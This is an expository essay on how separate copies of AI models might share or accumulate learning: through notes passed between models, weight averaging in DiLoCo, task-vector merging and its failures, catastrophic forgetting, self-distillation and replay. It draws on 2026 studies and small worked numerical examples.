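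Notes survive a change of model better because any model can read them. Tablan and colleagues tested this by giving each of two models the other's finished notes. Mistral Large's score rose from 6 to 29 percent with Sonnet's notes, well above the 17 percent it averaged while building its own. Sonnet's score rose from 25 to 31 percent with Mistral's notes. The second result is closer to what happens when a firm upgrades, since a stronger model takes over a weaker one's notes.

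Much was still lost in the handover. The researchers looked at tasks that the writing model had solved at least once but the reading model had never solved on its own. With the writer's notes, the reader succeeded on about 31 percent of its attempts at these tasks, in both directions. For the upgrade, the figure comes from only seven tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 63 percent.

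Tablan and colleagues cite a 2026 system, MemCollab, whose developers found that a model could do worse with another model's unchanged notes than with no notes. The notes contained the shortcuts of the model that wrote them as well as facts about the task.

A firm can avoid this kind of turnover by keeping the old model. If it has the weights, as anyone can with an open model such as Mistral Large, it can run them for as long as it has suitable computers, but it misses the improvements in newer models. A firm that rents its AI has less control, because the provider can withdraw the model.

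## Can what separate copies learn be combined by averaging weights?

A firm that saves its weights and notes can keep what one copy has learned, but Patel's automated firm also has to combine what thousands of copies have learned. The simplest way is to average their weights. How well this works depends mostly on how long the copies have trained apart. Averaging after every training step loses nothing, but averaging only once, after the copies have finished training, sometimes produces a model that can't solve a single school math problem.

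### Averaging after every step

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two copies of it read different piles of text. The error is (w − 2)² on the first copy's pile and 4(w − 7)² on the second's. The error is lowest at w = 2 for the first pile and at w = 7 for the second.

Both copies start at w = 0, where the gradient is 4 for the first copy and 56 for the second, an average of 30. If training moves the weight by a hundredth of the average gradient, both copies move to 0.30. They would also reach 0.30 if each moved by a hundredth of its own gradient, to 0.04 and 0.56, and they then averaged their weights. A single learner trained on both piles would reach 0.30 too, because the average of the two errors also has a gradient of 30 at w = 0.

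These results agree because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For n copies with the same weights w and gradients g₁ to gₙ, each step is

w(new) = w + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where η, the learning rate, is the fraction of the gradient that training applies. One learner would take the same step after reading all n piles as a single large batch. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, note the same equivalence for copies that each take one step on equal amounts of data. Most developers use a more elaborate rule that rescales each weight's change, but they average the gradients before applying it, so the equality survives.

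Hinton's claim about weight sharing therefore holds exactly in this case, apart from rounding errors. But one set of weights may still not suit every pile. In the example, training eventually settles at w = 6, a compromise that leaves an average error of 10.

The equality also requires every copy to calculate its gradient at the same weights. Copies working in a thousand offices could meet this condition if the firm kept their weights frozen while it collected records of their work and trained one model on all the records. The firm would then be pooling records, and would face the separate problem of continually adding new lessons to one model without damaging the old ones.

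Exchanging gradients after every step also requires a very fast connection. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 10 billion weights across separate sites. The sites needed a link of about 105 gigabits per second to spend even half their time computing, but only 1.4 gigabits per second if they exchanged results every 100 steps instead.

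### Averaging every 30 to 300 steps

Federated averaging trains a model on data that is spread across many devices, such as phones, and is too private or too large to collect. A server sends the current model to the devices, and each trains its copy for several steps on its own data. The server then averages the copies' weights and starts another round.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) applies this idea to large language models in data centers with slow connections between them. Each copy starts from the shared weights and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often 30. A program subtracts the shared weights from each copy's new weights, averages the differences, and adds the average, plus some momentum from earlier rounds, to the shared weights. Every copy then loads the updated weights and begins again.

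Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary parallel training, which averages after every step. They measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token, for models with 35 million to 10 billion weights. For the largest model, two copies that averaged every 30 steps ended with slightly lower loss than ordinary training (2.086 against 2.090), and four copies ended with slightly higher loss (2.096). DiLoCo used less than a hundredth of the communication. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for a model with 2.4 billion weights.

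Horoi and colleagues trained up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million weights. Every run read the same total amount of text, so each copy read less when there were more copies. The rise in loss therefore shows how much training the copies separately hurt the result. Ordinary parallel training reached a loss of 2.881.

| Copies, averaging every 30 steps | Loss with DiLoCo | Loss with IsoLoCo |
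|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

These differences are easier to judge as perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of about 18, and DiLoCo with 128 copies gave about 29.

The researchers' improved version, IsoLoCo, reached about 24 with 128 copies. It splits the averaged change to each block of weights into independent directions and makes the change the same size in all of them. The change is usually much larger in a few directions than in the rest, and most of the benefit came from shrinking it in those few.

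Waiting longer between averages did less harm than adding copies. With eight copies, an eightfold increase in the interval, from 30 steps to 240, raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 3.008, about as much as doubling the number of copies to 16. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and also found that loss rose with the interval, though less for larger models.

Both studies divided one dataset among the copies, so every copy had much the same things to learn, which would not be true of copies in different workplaces. If the two copies in the earlier example train separately until they finish, they reach 2 and 7. Averaging those weights gives 4.5, where the average error is 15.6. Averaging after every step would have reached 6, where the average error is 10. Gradients reflect the fact that the same miss adds four times as much error on the second pile, but a plain average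 of the finished weights does not. If both piles had the same error curve, both copies would have headed for the same value, and averaging only at the end would not have increased the error.

Frequent averaging limits this problem because the copies never get far apart, but it doesn't remove it. Horoi and colleagues list trouble settling on a good model among federated averaging's known weaknesses. DiLoCo's small losses are therefore probably close to the best case for copies that do different jobs.

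### Merging finished specialists

To merge finished specialists, a program first subtracts from each one the weights of the base model it started from. The result is the specialist's task vector, a list of how far fine-tuning moved each weight. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and τ₁ to τ_K for the task vectors of K specialists, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + c × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K) / K

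The number c sets the strength of the merge. Setting c to 1 averages the task vectors, and setting it to K adds them in full.

Horoi and colleagues point out that a round of DiLoCo uses the same arithmetic as a merge. But specialists usually train on different tasks and for much longer than a DiLoCo round, and a merge has no later rounds of training to repair the damage.

Averaging weights can dilute what each copy learned. Suppose a model has two weights, both 0 in the base model. Specialist A learned to read invoices by moving the first weight to 1, so its task vector is (1, 0). Specialist B learned to translate by moving the second weight to 1, so its task vector is (0, 1). Adding the vectors gives (1, 1), which has the full change each task needs. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), which has only half. With eight such specialists, averaging would leave an eighth of the change each task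 needs.

Now suppose specialist C needs the first weight to be −1. Adding A and C gives 0, the value in the base model, so the merge erases both skills. No other value works for both tasks, because A needs 1 and C needs −1. A model trained on both tasks together might use its other weights to tell which task it faces and respond accordingly. Adding task vectors can't create that ability when neither specialist learned it.

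If real specialists were all like A and B, developers could add their task vectors. *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight image-recognition specialists. The specialist in reading house numbers from photographs was 97.6 percent accurate. When the researchers added the task vectors of the other seven, its accuracy fell to 41.0 percent. Each specialist's training had also changed how it responded to images from the other tasks, because nothing in that training discouraged such changes.

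### How much merged models lose

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), Cao, Ran and colleagues tested whether a merged model does each task as well as the specialist in it, which is the standard Patel's firm needs. They took eight base models, with between about 300 million and 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of eight language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. They then merged each base model's eight specialists by five methods.

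Four of the methods typically lost between 10 and 25 percent of the specialists' accuracy, and the fifth, DARE, often lost much more. Larger models did no better. Plain averaging lost an average of 14 percent for the Qwen model with 3 billion weights and 19 percent for the one with 14 billion.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, plain averaging lowered accuracy at judging the mood of a sentence only slightly, from 96.0 to 94.5 percent. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 19.7 percent, well below the 50 percent that guessing would give. On the test of matching questions, the specialist scored 88.0 percent, while the merged models from all five methods each scored 63.2 percent. The identical scores suggest that the merged models gave the same answer to every question.

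Cao and colleagues also merged 25 randomly chosen groups of eight specialists from a public collection. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost over 30 percent of its score, and only one group kept every task within 10 percent of its original score. The choice of specialists mattered far more than the merging method. In one group, replacing a single badly matched specialist cut the largest loss on any task from 71 percent to about 18 percent.

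They found that specialists merged badly when their latent representations of the same text were far apart, and that five examples from each task were enough to spot these poor matches. They also proved that if two specialists' representations of the same input are a distance Δ apart, any single model's representation must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them, so its worst squared error is at least Δ²/4. The same geometry applies to the weights of specialists A and C, which are 2 apart, so any shared value is at least 1 away from one of them.

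The paper proves a minimum of a quarter of Δ². Its introduction gives a higher minimum, close to half of Δ², but the proof shows only that a well-chosen merge can achieve that figure, assuming the specialists blend smoothly. The lower bound also applies to any single model, including one trained on all the tasks together, so it can't explain why merging fails where joint training succeeds. A model can also give the same answers as a specialist without matching its representations.

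Some merges do even worse, producing a model that performs well below the base model all the specialists started from. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, studied 22 merges of two to eight specialists. Seven were destructive, meaning the merged model scored more than 10 points below its base on six general tests or could barely predict ordinary text. The other 15 stayed within about a point of the base or beat it.

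The merge they studied most closely combined a math specialist with a code specialist, both developed from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The researchers averaged the task vectors and then halved the result, so the merged model received only about a quarter of each specialist's change. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Test | Base | Math specialist | Code specialist | Plain merge | Repaired merge |
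|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 82.8 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 22.0 | 81.4 |
| MATH (competition math) | 38.2 | 53.6 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 63.8 | 56.2 | 68.4 | 27.4 | 62.8 |

Each specialist solved more than 80 percent of the school math problems, but their merged model solved only 22 percent. With the full average instead of half of it, the merged model solved none. The researchers merged only some of the layers and left the rest as they were in the base model. This may have caused part of the drop, because a specialist's layers learn to work together.

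Their repair, called PRISM, averages the task vectors, discards every change too small to stand out from the disagreement between the specialists, and shrinks the rest. The result altered only a thousandth of the weights in the merged layers, and the total change was about 2 percent of the size of the plain average, so the repair mostly works by undoing the merge. It brought the GSM8K score back to 81.4, still below the base model's 82.8. On MATH the repaired model scored 8 points below its base and 23 below the math specialist, so it had gained none of the extra math skill. On a second version of the programming tests it beat the base by one to three points, which on HumanEval was about five problems out of 164.

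### Merges that improve on their parts

Merging can also produce a model that is better at general tasks than any of the specialists that went into it. Companies already use merging, and Cohere has used it in training a commercial model. The most systematic evidence is in Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each of four base models, the researchers collected 12 specialists that other people had already published. Some were trained for mathematics, medicine, finance or particular languages, and one was trained to evaluate offers from the television program *Shark Tank*. The researchers merged random groups of these specialists and scored each merged model on 16 general tests.

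Only a quarter of the specialists beat their own base model, and the average specialist was 1.1 points worse. When the researchers merged two specialists with the simplest method, which in effect averages the task vectors, the merged model beat the base about half the time, and with six or more it always did. Merging all 12 raised the average score by about one point. For three of the four base models, the merged model also beat the best individual specialist, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The fourth had one unusually strong specialist, which scored 0.6 points higher than the merged model.

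One likely reason is that each specialist damages the base model in its own way. Averaging several specialists partly cancels harmful changes that point in different directions, while keeping the improvements the specialists share. More complicated methods, including some that remove conflicts between task vectors, mostly did worse than simple averaging.

In a smaller test, the same researchers merged math and medical specialists into one model, which did almost as well on each subject as a merge of specialists in that subject alone. This is encouraging for a firm whose departments do clearly different work, though the researchers compared the model with other merged models, not with the best single specialist.

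Ramesh and colleagues tried to prevent the interference by training each specialist a little further before merging. The extra training aimed to keep the specialist's original answers on its own task and to make it answer like the base model on the other specialists' tasks. In the two-weight example, this discourages A from changing B's weight.

It worked well for language models. The researchers merged five models fine-tuned from the same Llama model with 8 billion weights, each specializing in one skill: following instructions, writing code, mathematics, safety or working in several languages. Without the extra training, the best merging method kept 98 percent of the specialists' average performance. With it, the best result was 103 percent, and the merged model scored within a point of each specialist or better on all five skills. Much of the gain over 100 percent came from the safety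 test, without which the average would be about 101 percent. Of these experiments, this one came closest to lossless merging.

Image models benefited less. Eight specialists averaged 92.8 percent accuracy on their own tasks, while their best merged model reached 87.7 percent without the extra training and 89.8 percent with it. With 20 specialists, the corresponding figures were 91.3, 83.0 and 84.3 percent. Larger image models did better, but their merged versions were still less accurate than the specialists.

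Besides the finished weights, the method requires each specialist to train on examples of the other specialists' work, though nobody needs to supply the correct answers. In the main experiments, these examples came from the tests themselves, which could have inflated the results. But in a check on image models, training examples worked about as well as test examples.

Specialists are harder to combine when they receive similar inputs but should treat them differently. Among the image specialists, the most interference left after the extra training was between two that both read digits. Specialists trained for two offices that process the same invoices under different house rules would have a similar problem, because neither could answer like the base model on the other's invoices without giving up its own rules.

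### Why the results differ

The studies merged different things and judged the results by different standards.

| Study | What they merged | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Eight specialists, each in one narrow task | Each specialist on its own task | Typically 10 to 25 percent worse |
| Lee and colleagues | Two to eight specialists, most of them public | The base model on general tests | 15 harmless merges, 7 destructive |
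| Hitit and colleagues | Two to 12 public specialists with mixed purposes | The base and the best specialist on general tests | About one point better than the base with 12 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Five language specialists after extra training | Each specialist on its own skill | 3 to 5 percent better with the best methods |

Changing only the standard can reverse the judgment of whether a model succeeded. On the six general tests that Lee and colleagues used, their repaired model scored 67.8, almost matching the base model's 68.0. By the standard of Cao and colleagues, the same model scored 44 percent lower than the math specialist on MATH.

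A merge can also be harmless because it changes almost nothing. Lee and colleagues normally scale every task vector down to the size of the smallest one before averaging. When they merged three very different Llama specialists, the merged model scored within half a point of the base model's 60.2 with this scaling and 62.0 without it. General tests can also miss lost skills. Some of the specialists that Hitit and colleagues merged were trained to write code, but none of the 16 tests required writing a program.

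The other big difference is how far the specialists had drifted from their base model. Lee and colleagues showed the effect by training two specialists themselves from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one on Japanese web pages and the other on summaries of medical research. After each specialist had trained on a billion tokens, the merged model scored 55.4 on general tests, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both specialists on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Both improved in their own subjects, with the Japanese specialist's perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2, but the merged model's score fell to 35.8.

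At the original, slower learning rate, the researchers estimate that the pair would have become dangerous to merge after about 7.5 billion tokens. A copy writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would need nearly four months to produce one billion. That suggests copies could work apart for a long time before a merge would destroy their model, if the firm trained them on their experience at a low learning rate. But the merge might still not preserve what each had learned, as the specialists in Cao and colleagues' study show.

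Distance from the base model also explains an apparent disagreement about whether bad merges are predictable from the weights alone. Cao and colleagues tested four measures of conflict between task vectors, such as how often the same weight had moved in opposite directions in two specialists, and found no significant link with the losses. Such measures of direction also failed in Lee and colleagues' data, where bad merges showed less conflict of this kind than many harmless ones.

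What did predict collapse was a measure that includes the size of the changes. At each weight, Lee and colleagues took the variance of the specialists' changes, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For specialists A and C in the two-weight example, the variance at the first weight is 1 − 0 = 1. For A and B it is ½ − ¼ = ¼ at each weight. They then calculated a score for the whole merge from the formula

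score = c × √(average variance / K)

The researchers used nine merges to set a danger threshold for the score, then predicted the outcomes of 14 more merges before testing them. Twelve predictions were correct. Across all 22 merges, the score flagged five of the seven destructive ones and raised no false alarms. In hindsight, the size of the specialists' changes alone did better, separating all the destructive merges from the harmless ones.

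Five of the seven destructive merges included a Qwen code specialist, one of the specialists whose weights had changed most. When the researchers kept only the eight strongest directions of change in each block of weights, the math and code merge scored 65.1 on the general tests instead of 49.5. Limiting the changes in this way resembles the popular method of training a small set of additional weights and leaving the originals unchanged, so firms that fine-tune with that method may find their specialists easier to merge. They will still lose some skill, however. The public specialists in Cao and colleagues' 25 groups were trained with that method.

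Hitit and colleagues found the same pattern among methods, with those that moved the model furthest from its base doing worst. One of them, Iso-C, lowered performance by 5.4 points with 12 specialists. Yet Iso-C helped when used in IsoLoCo. In DiLoCo, the copies train on similar data and move only a short way, and the next round of training can correct any mistakes.

### How much knowledge the numbers carry

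Hinton's trillion bits measure the traffic between copies. When the copies have identical weights, that traffic can't contain more new information than the text the sending copy has read. A gradient depends only on the weights and the text, so another copy with the same weights could calculate the same gradient from the text.

In Horoi and colleagues' smallest runs, the copies together read about 524,000 tokens at each step. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token carries at most 15 bits, so the text comes to at most about 8 million bits. The gradient has one number for each of the model's 178 million weights, or about 2.8 billion bits if each number takes 16. It is more than 350 times the size of the text it was computed from but contains no additional information.

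The exchange saves computing, because no copy has to process the text that the others read. But if two copies read the same page, they send identical gradients, so their average is the same as either one.

The experiments also show that sending more numbers doesn't necessarily transfer more knowledge. DiLoCo reached almost the same loss as ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication. Lee and colleagues' plain merge changed nearly every weight in the layers it covered but did far worse than the repaired merge, which changed a thousandth of them.

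Ramesh and colleagues measured more directly what a merge preserves, using the share of a specialist's correct answers that the merged model also gets right. On the instruction-following test, one merging method preserved only 26 percent, and the extra training raised this to 79 percent. The merged model's overall score was then almost the same as the specialist's, 60.1 percent against 60.8. But of every 100 questions, it got about 13 wrong that the specialist got right, and about 12 right that the specialist got wrong.

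## Can one model keep adding lessons without losing old ones?

A firm can train a single model on what all its copies experience instead of merging the copies. But experience keeps arriving, so that model has to learn new lessons without losing old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning does this badly. In a 2026 experiment, a small model that learned twenty invented facts one after another could answer only 1 percent of questions about the earlier ones. With better training material, it could answer 46 percent.

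### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and takes each question as two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It first learned that the answer to (1, 0) is 1, which left its weights at (1, 0). It is then trained on a new lesson, that the answer to (1, 1) is 3. Its current answer is 1, which is 2 too low. Both weights affect this answer equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount until they reach (2, 1), where the answer is 3. But the model's answer to the old question is now 2 instead of 1.

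The weights (1, 2) answer both questions correctly, so the model could have learned both lessons. Training on the two questions together would find those weights, but training on the new question alone doesn't, because it reduces only the error on that question. If the new question had been (0, 1), training on it would not have changed w₁, and the model would still have answered the old question correctly.

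Catastrophic forgetting in a large model works the same way, because nothing in ordinary fine-tuning marks the weights that older abilities depend on.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in Qwen3 models. They invented facts that mostly contradict what a model has already learned, for example, that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of additional weights and merged it into the model before starting the next.

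They compared two kinds of training material. One repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. The other had 24 different examples for each fact, made up of rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with the usual rule. They then asked new questions, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid, or whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

Right after learning a fact from repeated sentences, the model could often recite it but not use it. Its score was 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer that stated the fact than when they required the right conclusion. When it learned from varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve its score on questions that required using the fact.

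After the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the models on the first nineteen and graded strictly. The model trained on repeated sentences answered 1 percent of the questions correctly, and the one trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. With a different set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

Another experiment tested whether a model remembers a fact because of how it learned the fact or because of what it learned afterwards. The researchers taught a model one fact, then ten more, and varied the material for each part separately. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the original fact.

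| Original fact taught with | Ten later facts taught with repeated sentences | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised the score by an average of 37.6 points, while using them for the original fact changed it by −2.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. A firm therefore can't protect a lesson just by teaching it well, because how long the lesson lasts depends on how the firm teaches later ones.

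Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. The researchers tracked the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact but typically kept 69 percent of the rise in log-probability from learning it. About 69 percent of its wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. These results suggest that newer lessons interfered with the old ones without fully erasing them. But the researchers didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

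The model's general ability also fell, which most firms would mind more than the loss of a few facts. After it was taught twenty facts with varied examples, the better of the two methods, its score on 100 questions testing math, general knowledge and following formatting instructions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent.

The main retention tests added twenty facts to a small model with 4 billion weights, so they can't establish how much a leading model would forget. Those facts contradicted what the model already knew, which probably made them harder to add than most workplace lessons, such as which language a client prefers. The tests didn't cover skills. Variety in the training sentences may also not be the only reason for the better retention, because the repeated sentences moved the weights further, and larger changes cause more forgetting.

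The experiment shows that severe forgetting can begin after very few lessons, long before a model runs out of space, since twenty sentences are very little text for a model with 4 billion weights. A firm that added one lesson every working day in this way would reach twenty within a month.

### Why a single experience is hard to store in weights

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much Llama 3 70B stores per token in its context and in its weights. For each token in its context, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results to consult as it writes. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold about 1.1 trillion bits. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store 0.075 bits per training token, roughly 35 million times less.

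The ratio exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and the model calculates the rest of the 320 kilobytes from the text and its own weights. But 17 bits is still more than 200 times 0.075 bits. The weights can't hold a transcript of everything the model read in training, so they keep mostly what recurs or helps to predict many other things.

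Patel concludes that a model can learn from a single example in its context, but that storing a whole career there would take too much memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, 440,000 tokens of context would fill as much memory as all of Llama's weights. Patel also concludes that weights are compact, but that a model must see a lesson many times in training before it sticks. Patel gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose model for suggesting edits learns from more than 400 million requests a day. This works because all the requests help the model learn the same thing, which is what kind of suggestion users accept. An AI worker at one company has much less data from which to learn about that company.

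The figure of 0.075 bits is an average for the original training, and one company's lessons would take up a tiny share of the weights. The harder problem is adding a rare lesson without disturbing the rest. One way is to use varied examples, as O'Neill and colleagues do, turning one fact into 24 pieces of training material. Patel also suggests a more speculative method he calls dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices in it. That would provide plenty of repetition, but the model would also learn any mistakes in the simulation.

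### Training a model to answer as if it had read the notes

Patel's more immediate proposal is on-policy self-distillation, which uses a model's ability to learn from context to teach its own weights. Suppose a copy has spent a week in a warehouse, and its context contains a log showing that one supplier is always late. The firm could train that lesson into the weights as follows:

1. Ask the model which supplier to use, without showing it the log, and let it write an answer.
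2. Show the same model the log and the question. At each point in the answer it has just written, calculate how likely it would now be to choose each possible next token.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model's choices without the log move closer to its choices with the log.
4. Repeat with other questions until the model without the log answers much as if it had read it.

If the model without the log gives the late supplier a 60 percent chance and the model with the log gives it 5 percent, training lowers the 60 percent. Where the log makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities already agree, so training changes little. "On-policy" means that the learner trains on text it wrote itself, so the corrections address mistakes it makes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the log would instead teach the model to recite it, and Patel points out that nobody gets better at a job that way.

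Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reported the most encouraging results in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They taught one model to answer science questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, one after another. With self-distillation the model kept each skill as it learned the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on.

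In another test, a model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Self-distillation got 89 percent of the direct questions fully correct, close to the 91 percent scored by a model that could read the right article while answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers got 80 percent. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98 percent and fine-tuning scored 80 percent.

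Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also relied on examples of good work by experts. The researchers left learning from messier material, such as conversations with users, to future research, and a warehouse log is more like that material than like expert examples.

O'Neill and colleagues tried three forms of distillation in their twenty-fact experiment. In each, the model with the fact in its context taught the model without it, using the prompts from the varied examples but not the prepared answers. In the off-policy form, the learner trained on answers the teacher had written. The two on-policy forms weight disagreements between the models differently, one by the teacher's probabilities (forward) and the other by the learner's (reverse).

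| Method | Questions about the first 19 facts answered correctly after the 20th |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on repeated sentences | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

Letting the learner write the answers helped, but fine-tuning on the prepared examples worked better. One reason may be the quality of the teacher, since Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the prepared examples, while in distillation a model with 4 billion weights taught itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. If the trend continues, self-distillation would suit the much larger models that firms use.

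Later studies were less favorable. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math, science, tool use and programming, in that order. They compared a form of self-distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers for being right. After the math stage, the score on a hard math test had risen from 33 percent to 56 with self-distillation and to 45 with reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34 percent in math and scored 10 percent in tool use, down from 49 before any training. A version whose teacher updated itself quickly collapsed to near zero. The model trained by reinforcement learning gained less from the math and science stages but finished above its starting point in every category.

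*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such studies disagree. It covers 1,200 training runs of 20 versions of self-distillation, on two models and five tasks. Most versions kept more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning that had learned the new task equally well. But on most tasks ordinary fine-tuning learned the most, while losing 3 to 21 points on general tests. Letting the teacher's weights follow the learner's helped up to a certain speed and did harm beyond it. That speed depended on the task and the model, so earlier studies that each tried one speed could easily reach opposite conclusions. Every run taught a single task to a fresh model, so the study can't show what happens as lessons accumulate.

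*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the method, using a simplified model of reasoning as paths through a graph. In that model, self-distillation changes only a small part of the graph, while ordinary fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths toward zero wherever they conflict with the new task. The collapse that Wang, Zhao and colleagues observed shows that the changes in real training aren't always so limited.

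### When new material repeats the old

Forgetting is much milder when the new training material includes much of the old. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, whose pretraining was continued on web pages collected after the original training had ended. Five of the six got better at questions about recent news, and five got better at questions about events from before the original cutoff. Average scores on thirteen general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

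The researchers' main explanation is that only 30 to 40 percent of the addresses in each new collection of pages had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had appeared before, so the models kept reviewing much of what they had already learned. In the two-weight example, this is like practicing the old question alongside the new one.

A lot of forgetting doesn't show up in the averages. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, the model that learned most went from wrong to right on 26 percent of the questions and from right to wrong on 9 percent. Across 191 training runs and settings, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 lost. Some of these changes are probably lucky or unlucky guesses, but no setting produced a large gain with almost no loss.

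A firm's new records may not include its old lessons. An accounting firm's July logs contain little about closing the books in December, so the firm would have to deliberately add December's records to the training data, a practice researchers call replay.

### Training the next model on all the logs

The simplest response to forgetting is to stop teaching a model its lessons one after another. A company could save a week of work from each of a million copies and add it to the training data for the next model, which would learn old and new lessons together. Supporters compare this to the way each human generation teaches the next.

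In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that training on everything at once works better than training on one piece after another. They trained a model on long documents and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. The model answered 41.5 percent of the questions correctly after training on a whole document at once, but 23.0 percent after training on it piece by piece, which was worse than the 29.5 percent it scored with no training on the document. The test used only 20 documents of this length, so the figures are rough.

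Suppose a developer starts with 15 trillion tokens of training text, as for Llama 3, and collects another trillion tokens of useful logs each month. If it trained a new model from scratch on everything each month, it would process 258 trillion tokens in a year to learn from 12 trillion new ones. Replaying only a sample of the old material would take far less computation. Öncel and colleagues found that a carefully chosen 6 billion tokens gave most of the benefit of 40 billion, and that performance leveled off within the first third of training. But replay becomes less reliable as the sample shrinks, and the sample may leave out a rare but important lesson.

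A lesson that one copy learns on the first day of the month reaches the others only after the month's logs are complete and the new model has finished training and testing. Until then, the other copies can repeat the mistake that led to the lesson. A memory store could share lessons that fit into notes sooner, but a tacit skill would have to wait for the new model.

Training a model directly on raw logs may teach it very little. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model directly on articles about natural disasters, it answered only 9 percent of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after fine-tuning on questions and answers about the same articles. A person or, more likely, another AI would have to find the lessons in the logs and turn them into good training examples.

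A model also can't learn much from its own unedited writing. It already predicts that writing as well as any model could, so over a large sample the gradients average out to zero. New information comes from outside the model, such as a customer's complaint, a failed test or a colleague's correction. If the logs don't record whether the work succeeded, training may make the model more confident in its mistakes. Patel notes that some outcomes, such as whether a business strategy worked, take months or years to appear, and that nobody can rerun the events a thousand times to see which decision mattered.

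The firm must also be able to keep the logs. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies update their models, describes replay as one of the most common ways to limit forgetting, but notes that storage and privacy restrict its use. Some systems have the model generate substitutes for the old examples, though these can drift from the originals or include events that never happened.

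Some factories produce so much sensor data that keeping it all and repeatedly retraining a model on it is often impractical. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. Methods designed to learn from each new configuration without forgetting earlier ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. These are not language models, but the case shows that some firms will need a model that learns from data in sequence.

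### Changing how the model learns

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the training method causes catastrophic forgetting. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* is an interview with Sutton and Khurram Javed, co-founders of the company Oak Lab. In it, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", and he and Javed propose a two-part cure.

The first is to give every weight its own step size, which sets how far training can move it, and have the model learn these step sizes as it goes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. In the two-weight example, a step size of zero for w₁ would leave the whole correction to w₂. The weights would move from (1, 0) to (1, 2), and the model would answer both questions correctly.

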